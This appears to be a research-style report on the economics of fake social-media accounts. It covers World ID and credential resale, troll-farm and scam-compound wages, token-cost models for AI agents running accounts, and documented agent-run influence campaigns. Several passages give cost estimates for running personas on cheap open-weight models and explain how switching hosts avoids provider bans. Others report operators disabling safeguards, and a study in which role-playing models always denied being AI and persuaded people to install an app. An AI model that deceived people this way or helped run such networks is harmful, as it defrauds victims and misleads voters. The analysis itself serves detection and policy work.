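The largest experiment is World, formerly Worldcoin, a project backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its Orb device scans people's irises and gives each person a World ID. At its US launch, participants received a cryptocurrency called WLD in return (Weiss, 2025). By April 2026, Zoom planned to use World ID on video calls and DocuSign was testing it for digital signatures, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

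World ID has three levels, based on a selfie, a government document or an iris scan. Each company chooses which level to require, so a World ID can mean different things on different sites. A selfie-based World ID may be weak evidence that its holder has only one.

#### Resale

Resale is the most direct threat to n × w because resale prices suggest what w might be. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* cited a Chinese report that sellers were offering iris verifications from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether they were genuine. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

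More recently, in April 2026, the pseudonymous crypto investigator ZachXBT alleged a much lower price, with verified Worldcoin accounts selling for as little as 50 cents, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million*. The article does not say which level of verification the accounts had. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* adds that ZachXBT accused the project of targeting people in low-income countries with small payments. If a credential tied to a unique person really costs 50 cents, credentials for 10,000 accounts would add $5,000 to the cost of a campaign.

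Rewards for enrolling can also create a market. In Berlin, a group reportedly made almost $700,000 by paying refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to sign up and hand over their tokens. Sherwood News' *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* puts the sign-up reward at 10 WLD and the token's peak price at just over $11, which implies that at least about 6,000 people signed up. The group wanted the tokens, but a similar group could have kept the credentials too and sold them at almost any price.

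Supporters can reply that even if people resell their credentials, an operation is still limited by the number of people it can recruit. An issuer could also ask for a new face scan when someone uses the credential, or cancel credentials linked to abuse. Both measures should raise w. But cancelling a credential could shut a poor person out of many services for selling something whose value they did not understand.

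#### Privacy and anonymity

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that even if World keeps no images, it still has to store and process a code derived from them that someone could steal. In October 2025, the Philippine privacy authority ordered World to stop processing data in the country, and Biometric Update reported that World would appeal.

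World says its ID does not reveal who someone is. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* confirms that the ID can show that a user is human without linking to other personal information. This protects anonymity less than having no check, but more than uploading a passport to every platform, which is the likely alternative if platforms require proof that each user is a unique person. People who post about an abusive employer or a repressive government may also doubt World's promise because they cannot test it.

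Huffman said that Reddit wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Age-verification laws make that promise harder to keep, because a government that can require proof of age could later require a name.

#### Exclusion and control

Any compulsory credential excludes people who cannot or will not get one. They may have no papers, live far from an iris-scanning Orb or refuse a scan for religious reasons. The usual remedy is to offer alternatives, as Google does with vouching. But attackers can use the alternatives too, so getting a fake account past the check costs only as much as the cheapest option.

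An issuer can also decide who counts as a person online. Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) argue that a fully decentralised system cannot verify at the same time that its users are human, unique and where they say they are. If they are right, a system that verifies all three must rely on a central authority for at least part of the proof.

Having several competing issuers would limit the power of each one, but makes it harder to hold each person to one account. If a platform accepts credentials from five issuers that do not compare records, one person can verify five accounts. An operator who pays that person $5 for an afternoon of enrolment would then pay $1 per account. The issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but that would restore some of the central control that having several issuers was meant to avoid.

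### What honest users pay

Device biometrics take the least effort, since many people already unlock their phones that way, but they exclude people without a suitable device. In the US test, the best passive system needed 2.3 seconds of processing, while the active system took 23 seconds, worth about 6 cents to someone who values their time at $10 an hour. According to Biometric Update, 93% of users in that test were satisfied. An iris scan requires a trip to an Orb, but one visit can serve many sites.

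Refusing genuine users is a bigger problem. Suppose a platform has 9,000 honest accounts and 1,000 fake ones. It uses the active system that refused 4.8% of genuine users and accepted 3.3% of attacks, and its bot detector flags 80% of the fake accounts and 1% of the honest ones.

| Who has to pass the check | Honest users refused | Fake accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 432 | 33 |
| Flagged accounts only | 4 | 226 |

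Checking everyone, rather than only suspicious accounts, removes 193 more fake accounts but also refuses 428 more honest people. This helps explain why X and Reddit check only suspicious accounts. The comparison assumes all attackers use forgeries. If they hired real people to pass the check instead, checking everyone would leave many more fake accounts in place and still refuse just as many honest people.

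Some people will also give up before they finish. Good public data on how many do so is hard to find, and abandonment was not one of the US test's main measures. If 5% of honest users gave up, the platform in the example would lose another 450 people by checking everyone, but only four or five by checking just the flagged accounts.

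## Running an account by hand, by script or by AI agent

Once an account has passed a platform's checks, a person, a script or an AI agent has to run it. A script costs almost nothing, a person needs a wage, and the cost of an AI agent depends on how much computation it uses. If agents mainly compete with people rather than scripts, they should greatly change scams and invented personas but have little effect on the sale of likes. Wages, market prices and model prices allow a rough test of that claim.

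### What people cost

Troll farms pay staff to post political messages from fake accounts, and journalists have reported what some Russian troll farms paid. Musser (2023) converted these reports into hourly wages in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, an operation with apparent links to the agency, offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour to a reporter who had applied for a job.

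Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments per shift, so each comment cost 7 to 11 cents. The Internet Research Agency expected its Twitter staff to post only five or six times an hour, so each tweet cost 46 cents to $1.91.

Scam operations need longer conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. These scammers build an online relationship over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake investment. In one Myanmar operation, 87% of the about 300 staff found targets and won their trust by text. Senior staff took over to ask for money.

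A few workers have described their pay and equipment. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Laos*, a Ghanaian man recalls that everyone in his compound had 10 or 15 phones. The Centre also reports that another man in the same economic zone did receive the $1,200 salary recruiters had promised. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a former English tutor in Myanmar who accepted a customer-service job at $715 a month in 2022, then found it meant running fake romance profiles on Instagram.

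If the $1,200 was also monthly and each phone ran one account, labour came to between $1.60 and $4.00 per account per day. Many workers earn less because traffickers force them to work and charge them inflated prices for basic goods. The compound still has to feed, house and guard them, but there are no good public figures for those costs.

Microtask sites pay people per task, usually to act from their own accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* covers a year of jobs on one such site in 2016–17, when 88% of 1.86 million tasks paid 5 to 20 cents. A like or upvote paid 11 cents on average. One client offered 12 cents for pasting three ready-made comments on YouTube, or 4 cents per comment, while another offered 30 cents for three comments in the worker's own words, or 10 cents per comment. The 2,290 YouTube accounts mentioned earlier also cost 10 cents each, before the site's fee.

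### What fake engagement sells for

Software delivers likes and views for much less than that. The NATO centre in Riga has bought fake engagement in repeated tests since 2019, and for three of them it reported both how much it paid and the quantities (Bay and Fredheim; Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023, *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*; Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues).

| Test | Spent | Comments | Likes | Views | Other | Average price |
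|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 3,530 | 25,750 | 20,000 | 5,100 followers | 0.55 euro cents |
| 2022 | €168 | 1,225 | 6,560 | 15,785 | 3,739 shares | 0.62 euro cents |
| 2025 | €252 | 17,553 | 37,814 | 27,653 | 16,025 shares | 0.25 euro cents |

The 2025 average needs some caution because the figures behind it may overlap with those from a separate test on adverts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report almost the same total cost and number of comments for both.

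Prices also vary widely around the average. In 2022, €10 bought about 200 comments or 90,000 views, according to the University of Cambridge. That is about 5 cents per comment and 0.011 cents per view, a 450-fold difference. Fredheim and colleagues valued 1.4 billion fake TikTok followers at no less than €1.9 million, or about 0.14 cents each.

By 2025, €10 bought 156,000 views on X. In the advert test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each. The price of comments fell partly because Instagram posts received more than three times as many as the researchers had ordered. Even so, nobody could be writing comments by hand at that price, since a Cyber Front Z comment cost roughly ten times as much in wages alone.

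Scripts had therefore replaced people in the market for likes, views and followers long before agents existed. People still did the work where the words mattered.

### What an agent costs per day

AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. They charge one price for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. An agent usually calls the model several times to complete one action, such as replying to a comment, and each call includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of the page. Its daily cost is:

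(actions × calls per action × cost per call) ÷ share of actions that succeed + human supervision

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap open-weights model, according to CometAPI. Morph (2026) listed DeepSeek's own prices in October as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, both doubling during weekday peak hours. At the expensive end, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

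An illustration in modelcompare.dev's *Claude Fable 5* assumes that each step an agent takes uses 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. One call of that size costs:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: (12,000 × $0.15 + 600 × $0.60) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00216
- Claude Fable 5.2: (12,000 × $8 + 600 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.12

In the low case below, an account posts or replies ten times a day, with a script doing the clicking and the model only reading and writing. In the high case, the agent operates the website itself and has to look at every page. A supervisor earns $20 a day, about what Cyber Front Z offered, and looks after 1,000 accounts in the low case or 50 in the high case. All inputs except the token prices are assumptions.

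| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 10 | 40 |
| Model calls per action | 2 | 8 |
| Input tokens per call | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 200 | 600 |
| Actions that fail | 10% | 20% |
| Supervision per account | $0.02 | $0.40 |
| **Daily cost, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | **$0.04** | **$1.26** |
| **Daily cost, Claude Fable 5.2** | **$0.91** | **$48.40** |

In the low case with DeepSeek, each call costs 0.072 cents, so 20 calls cost 1.44 cents. Repeating the 10% of actions that fail brings that to 1.6 cents, and supervision adds 2 cents, for a total of 3.6 cents. The 10% failure rate is close to that of Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of computer use, where it completed 89.3% of the tasks. An agent would probably fail more often on a live website that tries to keep bots out.

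The next table starts from the low case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 cents |
| 20% of actions fail | 3.8 cents |
| Peak-hour token prices | 5.2 cents |
| Three times as many tokens per call | 6.8 cents |
| 320 calls a day instead of 20 | 27.6 cents |
| One supervisor for 50 accounts | 41.6 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 instead of DeepSeek | 90.9 cents |

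The choice of model affects the cost most. With a cheap model, supervision makes up over half of the cost even when one person looks after 1,000 accounts, so a large operation would gain more from agents that need less supervision than from cheaper tokens.

Repeated text can lower the bill because developers charge much less for input that the model has recently processed and cached. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.003 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If 10,000 of the 12,000 input tokens in each call came from the cache, the high case would fall from $48.40 to $17.20 with Claude and from $1.26 to $0.68 with DeepSeek, ignoring any charge for storing the text. These prices can also change quickly. Cached input for the previous Flash model cost $0.007 per million tokens, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September, according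 to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

This calculation leaves out network traffic, which cost 6 cents a day in the earlier residential proxy example. That is more than the model and the supervisor cost together in the low case.

### Likes, comments and conversations

With DeepSeek, one successful action costs 0.16 cents in the low case and 2.2 cents in the high case, excluding supervision. Producing views with an agent would cost at least ten times their sale price. Followers sold for 0.14 cents each in 2022, which would barely cover the cost of the model.

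Payment records show how little a seller of fake engagement could spend on AI agents. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which contributed to the 2025 tests, traced about $10,200 a month to one address belonging to such a seller. At the average price in those tests, that is roughly four million items a month. If an agent performed each one at a cost of 0.16 cents, it would take more than half of the revenue, and a script already does the same job.

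Comments fall in between, because even the high case would leave a profit at the 2022 price of 5 cents, but at 0.7 cents only the low case would. A customer who only wants many comments under a post has no reason to pay for an agent. A customer who cares about the wording might pay for one, since buyers on the microtask site paid 6 cents extra for original text.

Operators seem to want such comments. The security company Cyabra, which analysed fake accounts for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, found that older accounts mostly interacted with each other. Newer ones use AI to write relevant replies under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people will see them.

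Agents have the biggest effect on long private conversations. According to Gressel and colleagues, a scam worker handles dozens of these at once. The table below assumes 30 conversations per worker, 50 replies a day in each, and one model call of 12,000 input and 600 output tokens per reply. It also includes Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-priced closed model that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*.

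| Who or what writes the replies | Cost per conversation per day |
|---|---|
| Worker paid $715 a month | $0.79 |
| Worker paid $1,200 a month | $1.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6.00 |

The cheap open-weight model costs about a seventh as much as the lower-paid worker, the mid-priced model costs about the same as that worker, and the most capable one costs far more than either worker. The higher prices may explain why insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, which for most of them meant ChatGPT. A compound that already holds hundreds of people also saves little by leaving them idle.

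Lower costs could also change whom scammers pursue. They now drop people who reply rarely, have little money or keep raising doubts, because winning someone's trust takes so much labour. Six weeks of conversation costs $33 to $56 with a paid worker and about $4.50 with the cheap model. If a successful scam brings in $20,000, scammers break even when one in every 360 to 600 targets falls for it if they use a paid worker, or one in 4,400 if they use the model.

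Both of those success rates are so low that wages probably don't limit these scams. A compound can recruit, house and control only so many workers, and police can raid it. Agents would remove much of that limit, so their main effect may be to let scammers target more victims, including people they now consider a waste of time. The senior staff who handle the money could then become the bottleneck. Insiders said that handling the money was too important to hand over to software.

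#### When an agent could replace a script

Agents could still take over some simple work if they kept accounts alive for longer. Suppose an account costs 60 cents to create. A script runs it for 1 cent a day, but the platform removes it after five days, so the total cost is 13 cents per account-day. If an agent running the same account for 3.6 cents a day made it last 30 days, the total would fall to 5.6 cents, making the agent cheaper even for an account that only clicks "like".

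The result depends on the price of a new account. If an account cost 10 cents, the script would cost 3 cents per account-day and the agent 3.9 cents. Operators therefore have the most reason to replace scripts with agents on platforms where accounts are expensive to create and scripted ones don't last.

### Whether people notice

Cheap agents are of little use to a scammer if victims can tell that they are talking to software. To test this, Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. The human and the agent both used tactics from real scammers' playbooks to build trust but kept the conversation platonic.

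Volunteers trusted the agent more than the human and sent it 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, the agent and the human each asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%, a difference of about six people.

Some volunteers wondered whether the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. It could recover from obvious mistakes. When it forgot someone's name, for instance, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that.

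The researchers then told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret odd moments once they know the truth. The signs may also have been visible to anyone with a reason to look for them. If so, warning people that a new contact could be an AI would help, but scammers choose people who are lonely and not very suspicious.

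The comparison may make the agent look better than it is. The humans it was compared with were university staff with six hours of training who took part during their normal working day, while real scammers have months of practice and managers who punish them for missing targets. The two partners also recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly well educated and probably more used to technology than typical victims.

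Volunteers also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about the first few messages, when most targets of a real scam stop replying.

The study's test lasted a week, while a real romance scam can last for months. The agent had to work from daily summaries because its models could not process the whole conversation efficiently. This is less of a problem now because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can process a million tokens at once. At 100 short messages a day, which might use 3,000 tokens, it could reread almost a year of chat before each reply. A one-week test cannot show whether it would stay consistent for that long.

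### Musser's estimates from 2023

Musser's paper was an early attempt to work out whether language models would save propagandists money. Musser used the reported wages and workloads of Russian troll farms to estimate that a short post written by a person cost 44 cents on average. Generating the text of the same post, about 40 tokens, with a commercial model cost 0.06 to 0.24 cents.

The saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because Musser expects most campaigns to have a person check every post. The paper assumes that checking a draft is two to ten times as fast as writing a post. On that assumption, a model saves money on average once a quarter of its drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, the cost per post falls by more than two-thirds, saving over $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts. Twitter had linked about 17 million fake tweets each to Serbia and Saudi Arabia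 by the end of 2021, so some states do work on that scale.

The assumption about human checking is now the most outdated. It puts the cost of reviewing each draft at about 9 cents, far more than the cost of generating the text. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues have since published posts on seven platforms without review, and Gressel and colleagues' agent talked to volunteers for a week. At the costs per action above, an operator who skips review can produce ten million posts with DeepSeek for between $16,000 and $216,000. Paying people to produce the same number would cost $4.4 million at Musser's average. Neither estimate includes the cost of the accounts.

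Token prices have fallen unevenly. Musser used GPT-4 at $60 per million tokens. Output from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now costs a hundredth of that, but Claude Fable 5.2 costs only a third less than GPT-4 did. Agents also process far more text than they generate. In the low case above, the model processes 8,000 input tokens for each action, whereas Musser had to count only the 40 tokens of the post itself. An agent's action with DeepSeek therefore costs between two-thirds and nine times as much as the text of a GPT-4 post did in 2023.

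For the same reason, computation may no longer cost much less than labour. In the high case, each successful action by Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1.20, nearly three times Musser's estimate for a post written by hand.

As Musser warns, the paper covers only the cost of writing posts, and maintaining a large set of fake accounts may cost more. As text gets cheaper, the accounts make up a larger share of the total cost.

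### Refusals and bans

Companies that run closed models can refuse a request or ban a customer. A refusal wastes a call, and an agent that posted the refusal message by mistake would expose its account. Musser assumed that a worker would need between half an hour and two hours to replace an account banned by an AI provider, at an average cost of $6.84.

If the provider bans a customer once in every 1,000 posts, the bans add about 0.7 cents to the cost of each post. At one ban in every 100 posts, they add 7 cents, which is the lowest rate Cyber Front Z paid for a comment. A provider that caught abuse this often could remove most of the advantage of using its model. Musser calculated that propagandists would go back to writing by hand if one in ten posts were detected.

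Scams that read like friendly conversation are difficult to catch, though. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues through three moderation tools, and none of the tools correctly identified any of the dialogues as a scam. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, but only because it misclassified harmless remarks, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness, as harassment. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which are more obvious fraud. The messages in a romance scam look innocent individually, and the request for money may come later from a person who isn't using the model.

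The models themselves offered no more protection. Gressel and colleagues instructed three closed models to play a human character, then asked each one 100 times, in various ways, whether it was an AI. Every answer was a denial. Newer models may respond differently.

A provider can look for patterns that a filter on single messages would miss, such as one customer running hundreds of personas. Anthropic keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which gives it more conversations to check for such patterns. But providers' rules had not kept scammers out when Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

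The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off an operator, who can run the model on private servers or rent it from any company that hosts it. Doubleword, for example, offers an earlier version of DeepSeek's Flash model at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, less than DeepSeek charges for the current version. An operator who loses access at one host can move the same agent to another.

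This weakens bans even against operators who prefer a closed model, because they can switch to an open-weight one if bans become too expensive. In Musser's analysis, perfect monitoring could raise the cost of a post by up to about 35 cents if the only alternative was writing by hand. If operators could instead use an open-weight model 90% as reliable as the closed one, the maximum increase fell below 2.5 cents.

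Insiders reported that some scam compounds strictly forbid the use of Chinese models such as DeepSeek, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Running DeepSeek's open weights on a server outside China should remove most of that risk. But Doubleword's version has 284 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so smaller operators will probably rent from hosting companies. Those companies could monitor and ban them, but operators could still use any host that didn't.

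## Agent-run account networks found so far

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on influence campaigns run almost entirely by AI agents built on Chinese open-weight models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false posts about politics. Its sources were security researchers and anonymous US officials. The officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their posts. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this.

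The sources called the campaigns crude. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) attributes two of them to the Iranian and Chinese states and two to private companies in Israel. Few details of the Chinese campaign are public. Officials said only that it tried the same combination of agents and open-weight models, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026).

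### Iran's meme accounts

More is known about the Iranian campaign because Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same network three weeks earlier. In both descriptions, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and attacked Republicans. The Times reported nearly 80,000 followers, and Meta reported 79,400. Meta found the network through an internal investigation and removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts.

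The two descriptions differ on what AI did. Meta says the operators used invented activists, students and graphic designers to manage meme accounts, and that AI made some of the content. It does not mention agents in this case, and says elsewhere in the report that it has not yet seen attackers use them "extensively at scale". The claim that agents ran the Iranian accounts therefore depends on the Times' sources. They could still be right, since US intelligence also looked into the campaigns and Meta cannot always tell what software controls an account.

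Even if agents did run the network, they can't have saved much labour. Workers in one Laotian scam compound had 10 or 15 phones each, so at one account per phone, three or four people could have run all 35 accounts.

The network's influence seems to have been modest. Meta told Axios that its reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited" (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The operators also direct-messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none of these attempts succeeded.

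It still did better than an earlier Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025. The Record reports that the earlier network had about 300 accounts and pages, 41,000 Instagram followers and minimal engagement from real users. The newer network had almost twice as many followers with less than an eighth as many accounts. Agents may have helped, but a meme account can also attract followers who just want the jokes.

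This case is mainly useful for estimating account lifetime, L, in the cost formula. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, so some may have lasted close to six months. Even if an account cost $5 to create, it would have cost about 3 cents a day over 180 days.

### IntelEye's purchased accounts

The Times traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. A US official said IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts joined discussions about Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

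IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, described a different arrangement, according to The Jerusalem Post. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek called the project defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and acknowledged that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

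Whatever the purpose of the accounts, real voters were reading comments from people who did not exist. Someone running a neutral test might post on both sides of an argument, but so would someone trying to inflame it.

The disagreement about where the accounts came from matters more for costs. If Sellek is right, the agents skipped registration, the stage where AI helps least. The official may then have used "created" loosely. Sellek has an interest in playing the project down, but no obvious reason to invent a purchase of 10,000 fake accounts.

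Sellek's figures also include the only success rate in any of these cases. The table below shows how that rate affects costs, assuming that each account costs 10 cents, lasts 30 days and is run by the cheapest agent in the earlier estimates, which cost 3.6 cents a day including supervision.

| Accounts that work | Entry cost per working account | Entry cost per day | Total cost per account-day |
|---|---|---|---|
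| All | $0.10 | 0.3 cents | 3.9 cents |
| One in ten | $1.00 | 3.3 cents | 6.9 cents |

The unusable accounts would have cost IntelEye almost as much as running the others for a month. It is unclear why they did not work. If they were already unusable on delivery, the problem was a low s, and a seller might have refunded the money. If the platforms disabled them when agents logged in, the problem was a short L, and IntelEye would have borne the loss.

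Agents would have saved far more labour here than in the Iranian case. At 10 to 15 accounts per worker, running 1,000 accounts would take 67 to 100 people. At the earlier estimate of $1.60 to $4.00 per account per day, their labour would cost at least $1,600 a day, compared with $36 for the cheapest agents. But those agents only have to write comments, and Sellek's agents had little success even with comments.

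### Comments to order

Meta's report also describes a much larger Israeli network, which appears to have sold influence to several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network's main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in eight countries. Clusters of automated accounts commented on their posts so that the platforms would show the posts to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

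The automated accounts used an AI company's model to write comments suited to each post. They reached the model through its API, a connection that lets one program use another. People seem to have chosen the clients' messages and built the brands, and Meta describes the commenting accounts as relatively unsophisticated. The system was closer to a script that calls a language model than to an agent that decides what to do next.

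A company called BlackCore may have run this network. France's agency for countering foreign interference, Viginum, blames BlackCore for smear campaigns in Angola, France, Scotland and Togo and in New York's mayoral election, according to Indicator's *Google liable for false AI Overviews, German court finds*. The network Meta reported targeted Angola, France, the UK, Togo and the New York race, but Meta does not name a company. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) found that BlackCore had also trained Angolan government employees and had them launch an influence operation under supervision, so people presumably still do some of the work in its operations.

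In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, an operation selling political influence used Claude to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

### When the model only writes

In most recent cases AI developers have helped to expose, people ran the accounts and used a model as a writing assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The operators asked ChatGPT for posts promoting the institute and for replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack. They also told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They copied most of the institute's articles from elsewhere on the internet,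 including 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked.

People also made the decisions in a Russian campaign aimed at African countries. According to OpenAI, quoted in ADF Magazine, the ChatGPT user sometimes entered Russian-language instructions from "their manager". Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages. In a third case, users linked to the Russian outlet Rybar had ChatGPT write batches of comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. The Record reports that one user also asked for help planning covert campaigns in Africa, including how to manage the accounts.

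These investigations show how using a closed model can expose an operator. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI shared what it had learned from the ChatGPT accounts. In the African case, Meta tipped off OpenAI. An operator who runs an open-weight model on private servers leaves no usage records with a developer, so investigators have to rely on what the platforms can see.

All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) uses invoices, a rare kind of evidence, to show that Russian operations in the Central African Republic used both models, partly for open-source research. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Invoices like these could eventually provide real figures for o, the running cost, though the cost of a subscription shared by several people would be hard to divide among fake accounts.

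### Commercial promotion and fraud

Fake accounts also promote companies. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network that praised the chipmaker Nvidia, defended its chief executive and attacked limits on chip exports. The article traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia stood to benefit, but that does not mean it paid for the posts. A small team could write thousands of posts for hundreds of accounts by hand, so the volume is not evidence that agents were involved.

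Fraud networks are far larger. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-made pictures, often religious or political, to attract comments in Facebook groups. People who responded might be told that they had won a prize and had to pay a fee to receive it. The posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track automatically generated content. The operators made the network look spread across many countries, but its core was in Nigeria. A small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of the accounts, so a limit on how many accounts can share a device would have raised the network's costs, whatever software wrote the posts.

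Meta says AI has not automated fraud from end to end. Scammers still need people to set up convincing companies, receive payments and launder the money.

#### An inventory without agents

One of the largest groups of fake accounts that Meta found this year was registered with a script, without AI agents. The operators, mostly in Pakistan, registered about 575,000 Facebook accounts in bursts, then left them dormant. Meta believes they were ageing the accounts for scammers to use later, although the operators may have planned to use them themselves.

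Dormant accounts are hard to detect because they do almost nothing. Meta noticed that many of these had unpronounceable Hindi names, such as rows of repeated consonants. That clue is unlikely to last, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could write 575,000 ordinary names for about $3.50 in output charges, assuming ten tokens per name. Meta also used signals from registration, which better names would not change.

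These accounts could have made up 16,000 networks the size of the Iranian one if Meta had missed them. Scripts can already produce far more accounts than any agent campaign found so far has used.

### Followers and what they cost

Most of these cases include a follower count, which is an imperfect measure of success. The table shows seven of the networks in Meta's report. Its totals add followers of Pages to followers of Instagram accounts, so they may count some people twice. A dash means Meta reported no advertising.

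| Network | Accounts and Pages | Followers | Advertising | Advertising per follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, several clients | 1,263 | 280,500 | $100 | 0.04 cents |
| France and Spain, for Russian interests | 38 | 189,600 | $21,400 | 11 cents |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 | – | – |
| Iran, aimed at the US | 35 | 79,400 | – | – |
| Russia, aimed at several regions | 40 | 64,600 | $27,600 | 43 cents |
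| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | 500 | – | – |
| Russia, Burke Institute | 24 | 400 | $6,400 | $16 |

Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described, so AI alone cannot explain why one had 700 times as many followers as another. The number of accounts doesn't explain it either. The Israeli network may have used automated comments instead of advertising, which would make its accounts valuable to their owner. But some of its followers could be fake. At the 2022 price of fake TikTok followers, 280,500 followers would cost about €390, and the Iranian network's 79,400 would cost about €110.

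People who follow an account aren't necessarily persuaded by it, and an operation can sometimes persuade people without gaining followers. The Burke Institute was trying to look like a respectable source, so one expert who cited its "sovereignty index" might have helped it more than thousands of people who liked a meme. There is no measure in any of these cases of whether anyone changed their mind, so they provide very little evidence about v, the daily value of an account to a political campaign.

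### How common agents are

Most state-linked campaigns on X do not seem to have switched to agents. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* tracked inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, while the number of posts fell by half. The company concluded that the operators were using AI to improve their posts but were not widely using agents to create accounts. Cyber Security News reports that the operators also reused older accounts for new campaigns.

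That makes economic sense, since reusing an old account avoids another entry cost and the closer scrutiny of new accounts. But a steady number of accounts shows only that agents are not opening many more, because an operator could hand an existing account to an agent without changing the total. The company identified the accounts with machine learning, which may also miss those that behave most like people.

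The detected networks are a biased sample. Crude campaigns are easier to find, so the known ones probably make agents look less capable than they are. Networks with many followers attract more attention, which makes the typical reach look larger than it is. Accounts that are still running do not appear in the data, so an average lifetime based on removed accounts would be too short.

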